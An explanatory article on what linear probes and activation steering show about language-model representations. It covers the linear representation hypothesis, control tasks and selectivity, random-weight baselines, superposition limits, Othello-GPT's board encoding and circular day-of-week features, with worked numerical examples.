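# What linear probes and activation steering can and cannot show about what language models represent

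## Activations, directions and what it means to represent something

Linear probing and activation steering are two methods for studying what happens inside a language model, the kind of neural network that produces a chatbot's text. A linear probe predicts a property of a passage, such as whether it is in French, from the numbers the model computes while processing it. Activation steering changes those numbers while the model runs, so researchers can see how the output changes. Researchers use both methods to argue that a model represents a concept, holds a belief or understands a task. They disagree about how much this evidence shows, partly because "represents" can mean several different things.

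### Inside the model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until these predictions are good.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At the start, every token position holds a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its place in the text. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at a position is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-token prompt produces about 1.3 million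 numbers. After the last layer, one more linear step turns the activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities. Each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. Researchers often take activations from there for this reason.

A model can also learn a task from worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the experimenters paired codes and names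 at random. When they instead rotated the whole colour space, which gave every code a new name but preserved the relations between colours, the model scored 36%. The model is unlikely to have seen those pairs in training, and Yetman takes the result as a sign that it had some representation of how colours relate to each other.

In this kind of learning, the *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence in the prompt, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. For example, the hypothesis that somebody has rotated the colour names has a tiny prior, but sixty consistent examples should give it a large posterior.

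### The two formulas

Write *h* for an activation. A linear probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

A score above zero counts as "property present". To find *w* and *b*, a researcher collects activations from labelled examples, keeps the model frozen, and adjusts the probe until its errors on those examples stop shrinking. The weights *w* form a direction, a fixed vector in activation space that stands for the property.

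Steering also needs a vector, and the usual recipe is a difference of means: the average activation on examples with the property, minus the average on examples without it. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, take each prompt twice, once with a response that shows the behaviour and once with a response that does not. With *v* as the resulting steering vector, the researcher picks a layer and replaces the activation there:

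h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away, though the size of the effect varies a good deal between behaviours and inputs. The later layers then run as usual on *h'*.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and two English sentences and their French translations gave these four points:

| Sentence | h | Probe score, w = (1, −1), b = 0 | v · h, with v = (2, 0) | After steering |
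|---|---|---|---|---|
| English A | (1, 2) | −1 | 2 | (3, 2), α = 1 |
| English B | (3, 4) | −1 | 6 | (5, 4), α = 1 |
| French A | (3, 2) | +1 | 6 | (1, 2), α = −1 |
| French B | (5, 4) | +1 | 10 | (3, 4), α = −1 |

The probe sorts all four correctly. The steering vector *v* is the French mean, (4, 3), minus the English mean, (2, 3), which is (2, 0). Adding *v* to English A gives exactly French A, and adding it to English B gives exactly French B.

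*v* works poorly as a probe because English B and French A both score 6, so no threshold can separate them. Adding the probe's own *w* to English A gives (2, 1), which the probe classifies as French but which matches neither French sentence. Even in a case this small, the best direction for reading a property can differ from the best direction for changing it.

Steering by αv always changes the probe's score by α(w · v), here 2α, so α = 0.5 brings an English sentence exactly to the probe's boundary. This follows from arithmetic and would hold even if the model's later layers used neither number, so only the model's output, and not the probe's score, can show whether steering had any effect.

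Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that *w* and *v* are different kinds of object stored in the same format. Doubling the first number of every activation in the toy model, then halving it again in the next layer, leaves the outputs unchanged. But *v* becomes (4, 0), *w* has to become (½, −1) to give the old scores, and the angle between them grows from 45 to 63 degrees. A small angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

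### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a direction might stand for a property predates today's chatbots. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between a network's vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between its vectors for "man" and "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 papers from 2025 that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", compared with two from 2022.

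The hypothesis is that models encode features as directions, where a feature is any concept or relation that a researcher tries to measure or alter. In its strong form, every feature a network uses has a direction, while in its weak form only some need to. A single feature with another shape would refute the strong form, and days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are a well-known candidate. No such exception can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that the feature wasn't one of the "some". A long run of successful probes supports the weak form but adds little support for the strong one.

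The phrase "encodes as a direction" is also ambiguous. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three senses in which researchers use it.

- **Subspace.** The differences "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and so on all lie along one common line.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the concept's value, for instance the probability that the next word will be French.
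- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector changes the concept's value and leaves other concepts alone. A vector that turned kings into queens and also turned the text into French would fail.

Park and colleagues proved that the three senses fit together at one place in the model, the activation just before the final scoring step. The reason is easy to see for measurement. The model scores each candidate word by multiplying the activation with a stored vector *u* for that word, and if one subtracts the score for "king" from the score for "queen", what remains is

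log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

This is a probe score with *w* = u(queen) − u(king), so the architecture itself makes linear reading possible at the final layer. It does not guarantee that other male–female pairs give the same direction. Park and colleagues tested whether they do in LLaMA-2, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights. They took 27 concepts, including gender, plural forms and pairs of languages, and compared each word pair with a direction computed from the concept's other pairs. For 26 of the concepts, all except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs lined up with that direction much better than random words did.

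To steer the model, Park and colleagues had to convert the reading direction into a steering vector by multiplying it by the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors. (Yao and colleagues prove that no general rule can turn a probe into a steering vector without some extra choice of this kind.) With the prompt "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As Park and colleagues increased the strength of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" fell out of the top five. In a companion test, the same vector did not shift the odds between "King" and "king".

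The result is neat but narrower than its many citations suggest, because the proof covers only the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure, and the strongest steering, in the middle layers, where the theorem does not apply and nobody has yet explained the pattern. A researcher who cites Park and colleagues to justify probing layer 15 is relying on a proof about a different layer.

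### A claim about one model, one layer, one feature, one dataset

Lee and colleagues think the question "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. A claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the location inside the model, the definition of the feature and the evaluation data. Changing any of these can reverse the conclusion.

A linear probe can do badly because it was trained to find the wrong feature, even when the model encodes the board linearly. Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones using the model's activations were only 62–75% accurate. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes on the same model to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, and accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of its seven layers.

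The choice of data can matter as much. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the "a is to b as c is to what?" puzzles on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Names also mislead, because papers use the same name for different things. One paper uses "gender" to mean the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen", while another uses it to mean what a model assumes about a nurse's gender.

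Lee and colleagues propose a fixed wording for claims that a feature is linearly represented, so that such claims can be shown to be wrong. In their wording, a feature is linearly represented at a given layer of a given model, over a given set of inputs, if some linear map predicts it from the activations with an average error below a stated tolerance.

The drawback is that each result is narrow. A success on one model may not carry over to the next, and new models arrive constantly. But researchers can build a general result from narrow ones by looking for the conditions under which they hold. Merullo and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, found that relations such as country–capital tend to have a linear form when the two names often occur together in the training text, and that rarer pairings such as company–CEO tend not to. This is a more useful hypothesis than "relations are sometimes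 linear", and a later experiment could refute it.

### What "the model represents X" can mean

Machine-learning papers often call any internal activation a "representation". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets this thin use apart from the one that philosophers of cognitive science have in mind, where the representation has to help explain what the system does. In that stronger use, "the model represents X" can make three separate claims:

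1. A decoder of a stated kind can predict X from the activations. In short, X is *decodable*.
2. The model uses that information when it produces its output.
3. Changing the activations in a stated way changes the output as one would expect if X had changed. In short, X is *steerable*.

Yetman's analogy of a paper map of Toronto shows why a system doesn't necessarily represent everything that can be decoded from it. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock, and an expert could decode either. A driver uses only the information about the streets, so for the driver the map represents the streets and not the ink. Activations must also carry a lot of information that the model doesn't use, because nearly everything in a text correlates with something else.

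For an activation to represent something, the model has to use it for the information it carries. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map is using it, but not for its information about Toronto. The claim about steering includes the words "as one would expect" for this reason. Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If that diagnosis is right, rewriting the activation from verb to noun should make the model accept the sentence. If the rewrite only makes the output worse, or changes it in some unrelated way, the result doesn't support the diagnosis.

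For Lee and colleagues, a model uses a representation if the right intervention produces the right change. This definition treats use and steerability as the same thing, but the best-known steering demonstration gives a reason to separate them. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in many languages. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) concludes from this that the feature is a causal lever that the system exploits. The experiment does show that changing the feature changes the model's output. But the feature never reaches that value in normal operation, so the large effect is weak evidence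 about what the model ordinarily does with it. A better test of use is to remove the information at its normal strength, leave the rest of the activation alone, and see whether the model gets worse at questions about the bridge.

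## What a high linear-probe score establishes

A high linear-probe score establishes that a weighted sum of a model's activations can predict a property. The score alone doesn't show that the model learned the property in training, or that the property is one of the main things its activations encode, though many papers draw these conclusions. Probes can also score well on untrained networks, or by memorising a label for every word. A low score can mislead too, since a model can store a feature in a form that no linear probe can read.

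### Training a probe

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure for testing whether a model's activations distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Each sentence has a label, 1 for grammatical and 0 for ungrammatical, and one activation, usually taken from the full stop at the end.

The choice of token and layer affects what the probe can find. At the last token, a probe finds only the information that the model has carried forward to that position. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) instead averages the activations over all the tokens. Averaging picks up information from anywhere in the text but dilutes a signal that appears at a single word. The paper also trains a separate probe at every layer. In a model with 32 layers, the best of the 32 scores will be high partly by luck, so a careful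 researcher picks the layer using one set of sentences and reports the score on another.

Next comes the fitting. The probe turns its score into a probability, p = σ(w · h + b), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that make this quantity as small as possible:

−(average log-probability of the correct label) + α‖w‖²

The second term is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. (This α is unrelated to the steering strength.) A linear probe needs some regularisation because it has as many weights as the activation has numbers. With 1,000 sentences and activations of 4,096 numbers, some *w* will almost always sort the training sentences perfectly, even if the labels were random. The researcher tries several values of α and keeps the one that works best on sentences outside the training set.

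The final score comes from a further set of sentences that played no part in these choices. For yes-or-no properties it is usually accuracy or AUROC. For quantities, such as a word's frequency, it is usually R²:

R² = 1 − (probe's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average)

An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

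Testing a probe on new sentences shows whether it has only memorised randomly assigned labels. A probe can still score well by relying on a confound that the new sentences share, such as ungrammatical sentences being longer. The test also can't show whether the model's training contributed to the result.

### What a probe can read from an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes the same check for neural networks, which is to run the whole analysis on a system that cannot contain the mechanism and see whether the analysis still finds it. The paper demonstrates this on BERT, an early Google language model, with random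 weights in place of the trained ones. A probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

A probe's success on a random network can be real, unlike the salmon result, which was a statistical accident that disappears after correcting for the number of brain regions tested. Even random weights turn different words into different vectors, and words like "awful" and "superb" are strong evidence of whether a review is positive or negative. The network passes on this information from the text in a form that the probe can use.

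Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, make this into a general argument. If we compute a thousand cosine waves of a quantity *z*, such as the horizontal position of an object in a picture, using random frequencies, some weighted sum of them will come very close to *z*. Training the probe finds those weights, even though nobody designed the waves to encode *z*. They prove that this works for any target that is smooth enough relative to the random features, and that the number of features required grows only in proportion to the number of quantities. Halving the tolerated error at most doubles the number of features required.

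A linear probe can therefore score highly whether most of the variation in the activations follows *z* or most of it is unrelated to *z*. In the second case, *z* is only one of many properties that a linear probe could extract. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to distinguish the two cases.

The main one is reverse predictivity, which predicts the activation from the property instead of the property from the activation:

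reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ(z) is the best linear prediction of the whole activation from *z*, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over inputs. Reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that *z* accounts for. Suppose an activation has 100 unrelated numbers of equal variance, and two of them are an object's horizontal and vertical position. A probe can read the position perfectly, so forward R² is 1, but reverse R² is only 2/100, or 0.02.

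Even two perfectly encoded quantities can account for the variance along only two directions. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore compare reverse R² with the maximum that *r* independent quantities could reach, which is the share of total variance along the *r* most variable directions.

Spectral concentration uses only those *r* most variable directions. It rescales them to equal variance and measures how much of the variation along each one is a linear function of *z*, so a value near 1 means that nearly all of the variation along these directions is a linear function of *z*.

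Transfer means training the ordinary probe under one condition and testing it under another, such as pictures in a different drawing style. A probe that reconstructs *z* from entangled features may depend on details that change with the style.

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests in a simulation where they knew the answer. They drew two numbers at random, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine waves, and fed the result to a small neural network. They left one version of the network untrained and trained two others to output the original numbers, one of them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The untrained network's forward R² reached about 1 at a width of about 100 units, so from that width on they could not use a forward probe to distinguish it from the trained networks. At a width of 1,024 the results were as follows.

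| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | near 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | near 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Reverse R² clearly distinguishes the untrained network from the trained ones, while the other two tests do so much less clearly at this width. Weight decay also makes a difference, because reading *z* from a low-variance direction takes large weights, and penalizing them pushes *z* into high-variance directions. The two trained networks perform the task equally well and are equally easy to probe, but a fifth of the variance in one of them comes from something other than *z*.

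Real image models fell between the extremes. Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals and probed DINOv3 for the positions of all six. Forward R² was 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Part of that gap came from the regularisation, since tuning the penalty separately raised the random network to 0.66. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model reached 35% of the ceiling and the random one 5%. When the drawing style changed between training and test, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. Training raised every score, but the positions were still far from dominating the activations.

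All the trained encoders in this study are vision models, so applying the result to language models is an inference. The theorem covers any input, and most language models have far more than 100 numbers per activation, but the width that random features need depends on the target. Whether a paragraph is sarcastic is a far less smooth function of its words than a position is of two coordinates. Even in the cartoon scenes, the probe recovered little about the animals from the random network (R² of 0.17), which had 768 numbers per activation. The only way to learn what random weights can do for a given property is to run the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model. This takes little compute, and a paper that reports a probe score without it leaves out the most informative comparison.

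Low scores on the new tests are hard to interpret for language models. All three tests are linear, so a model that faithfully encodes a quantity along a curve, such as the days of the week around a circle, will also score low. Reverse predictivity can also be low because a language model's activations have to carry many features at once. The feature "this text is French" might account for a thousandth of the variance even if the model relies on it in every sentence. On two standard image benchmarks, the trained model had a higher forward R² than the random network but a lower reverse R². Reverse predictivity is a good test of whether a property dominates the activations, but the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis doesn't require that.

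A probe can also beat the random baseline by a wide margin and still leave open how the model organises the information. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences such as 2, 1, 7. Adding a "2" direction, a "1" direction and a "7" direction could not represent the order of the digits, because 2, 7, 1 would give the same sum. Zhang and McCoy fitted a structure that ties each digit to its place in the sequence. Using only this structure, they could calculate weights for linear probes that performed about as well as trained ones. The trained probes' success is therefore as consistent with a representation whose basic units are pairs of digit and place as with a list of separate features.

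### Control tasks and selectivity

Probing a random network shows how much a probe can read without any training of the model. A different check measures how much the probe can learn by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this check for probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The paper used ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard.

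Their control task keeps the words and the 45 possible tags but makes the tags meaningless. Each word in the vocabulary gets one tag at random and keeps it everywhere. If "dog" draws "adverb", then every "dog" in every sentence counts as an adverb. No linguistic knowledge helps with this task, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its scores on the two tasks:

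selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

The table gives their results in percent. The untrained network has ELMo's trained vectors for single words, but random weights in the layers that combine words into sentences.

| Probe and activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
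| Linear probe, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear probe, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the small neural network score almost the same on real tags. But the neural network also learns almost all the random tags, so its 97.3% on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo's activations sort words by part of speech. This is a major reason to use linear probes. Linear probes can also memorise, however, and this one scored 71.2% on the random tags, far above chance. Restricting it to ten dimensions lowered that score to 64.0% and reduced its accuracy on real tags by only 0.2 points.

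Selectivity also changes how the layers compare. Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than those on layer 2, and several earlier papers concluded that layer 1 encodes parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in layer 1 and that probes use it as a shortcut. The untrained network comes within 0.3 points of layer 2 on the real task, but more of its success may come from recognising words.

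Selectivity has its own weakness because it assumes that only the probe can learn a control task. To look up the tag for "dog", the probe must first identify the word from the activation, which is easier with some activations than with others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where this reversed the ranking of probing methods. A method based on prompts scored 74.5% on the control task, less than 20 points below its score on real tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

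*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag every time. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise the vocabulary and guess the most common tag for new words, which is not the best strategy for any real language task. The scores on the two tasks therefore measure performance on different kinds of problems, and a difference of zero between them has no clear meaning.

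Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, define decodability as selectivity, the probe's score on the real labels minus its score on control labels, and track it through the training of two small Pythia language models. For two properties of sentence structure, one of them the distance between a word and the word it grammatically depends on, selectivity was negative from the first checkpoint to the last. This happened because the control labels depend only on word identity, which is easier to read than the context that determines the real labels. Negative selectivity therefore doesn't show that the models lack information about sentence structure.

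For the statistics of word sequences, the distortion was in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues ensured that no sequence in the test set also appeared in training, so the control probe had no basis for its predictions and its R² was negative. Subtracting this negative number made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. In both cases, the two raw scores are easy to understand, but the difference between them is misleading. The rise in selectivity over training was still informative because the control score hardly changed.

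High selectivity rules out one shortcut, memorising labels word by word. A researcher who worries about another shortcut has to build a control for it. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6 points, although its upper layers had learned nothing about how words combine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as current practice and treats a high value as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but the untrained network's result is a reason to be more careful.

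*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. One control gives every position its own random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on these shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting something besides position.

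*Refit the Probe* (2026) examines labels that can change at each step of a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control swaps whole series of labels between sequences, which preserves how the labels change over time but breaks their link to the input. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost exactly 100%.

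A simpler and very common control is to shuffle the labels example by example. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models sorted cases into three classes according to the evidence the model had received. They were 69% to 91% accurate with real labels and averaged 33%, which is chance, with shuffled ones. The paper correctly takes this gap as evidence that the probes depend on meaningful labels, but the test is easy to pass. Shuffling removes every pattern, so a probe can beat chance on new examples only if something is wrong with the experiment, such as test data leaking into training. A sentiment probe that had only learned to spot the word "awful" would also pass. Hewitt and Liang's control is harder to pass because its random labels leave a pattern for the probe to learn.

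The best way to check whether a probe is only spotting words is to compare it with a classifier that never sees the activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains such a classifier on strings of three to five characters from the input text and compares its score with the probe's. One test in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires the probe to beat a similar baseline by at least ten percentage points. If the text classifier scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is evidence about the dataset and not about the model.

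### Features that are linear but not linearly readable

These controls guard against reading too much into a high score. A low score can also be misleading if the model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

Suppose a model has activations of two numbers and stores three features in them, of which exactly one is active at a time:

| Active feature | h |
|---|---|
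| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 0.5) |
| C | (1, −0.5) |

Each feature has its own direction, so this model satisfies even the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. But A lies exactly halfway between B and C. A linear score at a halfway point is the average of the scores at the two ends:

score(A) = ½ score(B) + ½ score(C)

If B and C both fall below the threshold, A does too, so no linear probe can pick out A. Whatever the weights, A either scores higher than one of the others and lower than the other, or scores the same as both. The AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

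The information is still there, because the rule "A is active if the second number lies between −0.25 and 0.25" is always right. Two units in the model's next layer could apply this rule, one responding when the second number is positive and the other when it is negative. The model could therefore use feature A constantly while a linear probe failed to detect it, even though a more expressive probe would detect it easily.

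Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, work out how many dimensions it takes to avoid this problem. They give each feature a representation vector *a*, which the model adds to the activation when the feature is active, and a probe vector *b*, which reads it back. If feature *j* has strength *z*ⱼ, the probe for feature *i* returns

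bᵢ · h = z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ · aₘ)

The researcher wants only the term for feature *i*. Every other active feature adds interference unless its representation vector is at right angles to *b*ᵢ. In the example, a probe at right angles to the vectors for B and C is also at right angles to their average, so it returns zero for A.

Suppose *m* is the number of features and at most *k* of them are active at once. To keep the total interference below some error ε, it is enough to keep each overlap below ε/k. The overlaps between random directions shrink with the square root of the number of dimensions, so the dimensions have to grow with *k*². Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer arrangement can do much better. A non-linear decoder can do much better, because it can search for the small set of features that would add up to the activation it sees. Up to constant factors,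 the numbers of dimensions are:

- non-linear reading: k log(m/k) is enough
- linear reading: at least (k² / log k) log(m/k)

The lower bound also holds if each feature is either on or off and the probe only has to put it on the right side of a threshold.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply these formulas to a million features with 100 active at a time. Reading the features then takes about 920 dimensions with a non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions. If these figures are right, that is more than enough for a model to store all its features linearly, but far too few for linear probes to read them all.

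The figures are only illustrative, since the formulas leave out constant factors and nobody knows how many features a real model has. The bound also covers every feature in every possible combination. Real text contains a tiny fraction of these combinations, and the ones that would cause errors in a probe for one common feature may never occur. Even under the linear requirement, the number of readable features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if *k* is fixed.

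A linear probe is therefore most likely to fail on a combination of features that its training data didn't include. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on simulated activations. In the simplest version, feature 1 appears in training only together with feature 2, so a probe for feature 1 can score well by detecting feature 2. At test time, feature 1 appears with feature 3 instead. In simulations with up to 500 features, linear probes were 83% accurate on the new combinations. Sparse coding, which searches for a small set of active features separately for each input, reached 92%. It reached about 97% when given the true feature directions, so the information was present in the activations.

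The gap nearly disappeared on real activations. Across eight text-classification datasets with the language model Gemma-2-2B, linear probes averaged 95.6% and sparse coding 95.8%. These datasets draw their training and test texts from the same mix, so they don't contain the new combinations of concepts that led to failure in the simulation. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark of natural text holds back known combinations of concepts, so the failure they found in simulation remains untested on language models.

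## Features that no single direction captures

Some features have no single direction, so a linear probe for them can fail even when no other feature overlaps with them. This differs from superposition, which can hide a feature that does have its own direction. Four points are enough for an example.

### Exclusive-or and the wrong label

An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In the board game Othello, a piece is white when exactly one of these statements is true: the piece belongs to the player about to move, or black is about to move. The variable *o* is +1 for the mover's pieces and −1 for the opponent's, and *t* is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

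| Piece belongs to | To move | (o, t) | Colour | o × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the mover | black | (+1, +1) | black | +1 |
| the opponent | black | (−1, +1) | white | −1 |
| the mover | white | (+1, −1) | white | −1 |
| the opponent | white | (−1, −1) | black | +1 |

No weighted sum of *o* and *t* separates all four rows by colour. The two black points and the two white points have the same midpoint, (0, 0). A linear score that is above zero at both black points must be above zero at (0, 0), so it can't be below zero at both white points, because that would put (0, 0) below zero too. A linear score can therefore classify at most three of the four points correctly. For example, *o* + *t* − 1 is wrong only in the last row. Its AUROC is still 0.5, like that of every other linear score on these points.

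Adding the product o × t as a third number lets a weighted sum give the colour, because the product is +1 for every black piece and −1 for every white one. The first two numbers already determined the colour, but no weighted sum of those two could extract it.

This explains why linear probes for black and white did so poorly on Othello-GPT. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, reported that small neural networks could read the board well, and the contrast at first looked like good evidence against linear representation. The linear probes' best score was 75%, but a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every piece at random would score about 73%, because nearly half the squares are empty on average over a game.

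In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) solved the problem by labelling squares "mine", "yours" or "empty". Their linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while one on an untrained copy of the network never exceeded 37%. In hindsight, the labels make sense because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so whether a move is legal depends on which pieces belong to the player making it, not on their colour.

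In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda speculates that the earlier non-linear probes read ownership and turn separately, then combined them with an exclusive-or to get each piece's colour. One of his experiments supports this. On black's turns alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for colour should work. It was almost perfect, and it also worked reasonably well on white's turns once he flipped its output.

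To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added them to the activations at several layers, for instance to turn one of the opponent's pieces into the mover's own. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model wrongly included or omitted an average of 2.72 moves per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. Late in the game, however, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model may also have simpler ways to find them.

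The earlier edits, which used the non-linear probes, had worked nearly as well, with 0.12 errors. Nanda had taken their success as moderate evidence that the encoding was non-linear, but it turned out to be linear. An intervention can change the output as expected even if the researcher's description of the encoding is more complicated than necessary.

### Circles

Days of the week are a different case, because here the label is right and one direction still isn't enough. A line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. A circle avoids this by giving day *d*, numbered from 0 to 6, two coordinates:

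(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

A linear probe for "is it Wednesday?" would be perfect on this circle, as would one for any other day, because a straight line can separate any one corner of a heptagon from the rest. But a linear probe for the number *d* would reach an R² of only 0.66. All seven yes-or-no probes can therefore be perfect even when no single direction encodes the day of the week.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) looked for features that no single direction captures. They call a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if some rotation of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. For example, a location feature could be reducible if latitude and longitude are independent. The two coordinates of a point on a circle can't be independent, because knowing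 one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It grouped similar directions into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster for irreducibility. The clusters in which days, months and years of the twentieth century form circles all ranked in the top 30. The search found few other interpretable clusters, and it is unclear whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

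A circle in the activations might still play no part in the model's answers, so Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and equivalent prompts with months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. Its circles can be decoded, but nothing suggests that it can use them for this arithmetic.

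Engels and colleagues then replaced the circle's two coordinates in Mistral and Llama with those of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this moved the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the new day. Averaging the rest removes any other information about the original day, so the experiment shows that the circle is enough to determine the answer on these prompts. The models may still use other information when they run normally.

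A circle also limits what a single steering vector can do, because the direction for "one day later" is different at every point on the circle. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves Monday forward by one day. Adding the same vector to Thursday moves it slightly backwards, to an angle between those of Wednesday and Thursday.

### Several dimensions or no linear subspace

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah argued that circles contradict only one of two claims that the linear representation hypothesis had combined. The contradicted claim is that every feature has only one dimension. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that the model combines them by addition and that a more intense feature is the same vector made longer. Olah thinks this second claim matters far more. If it were false,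 he writes, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a model's weights.

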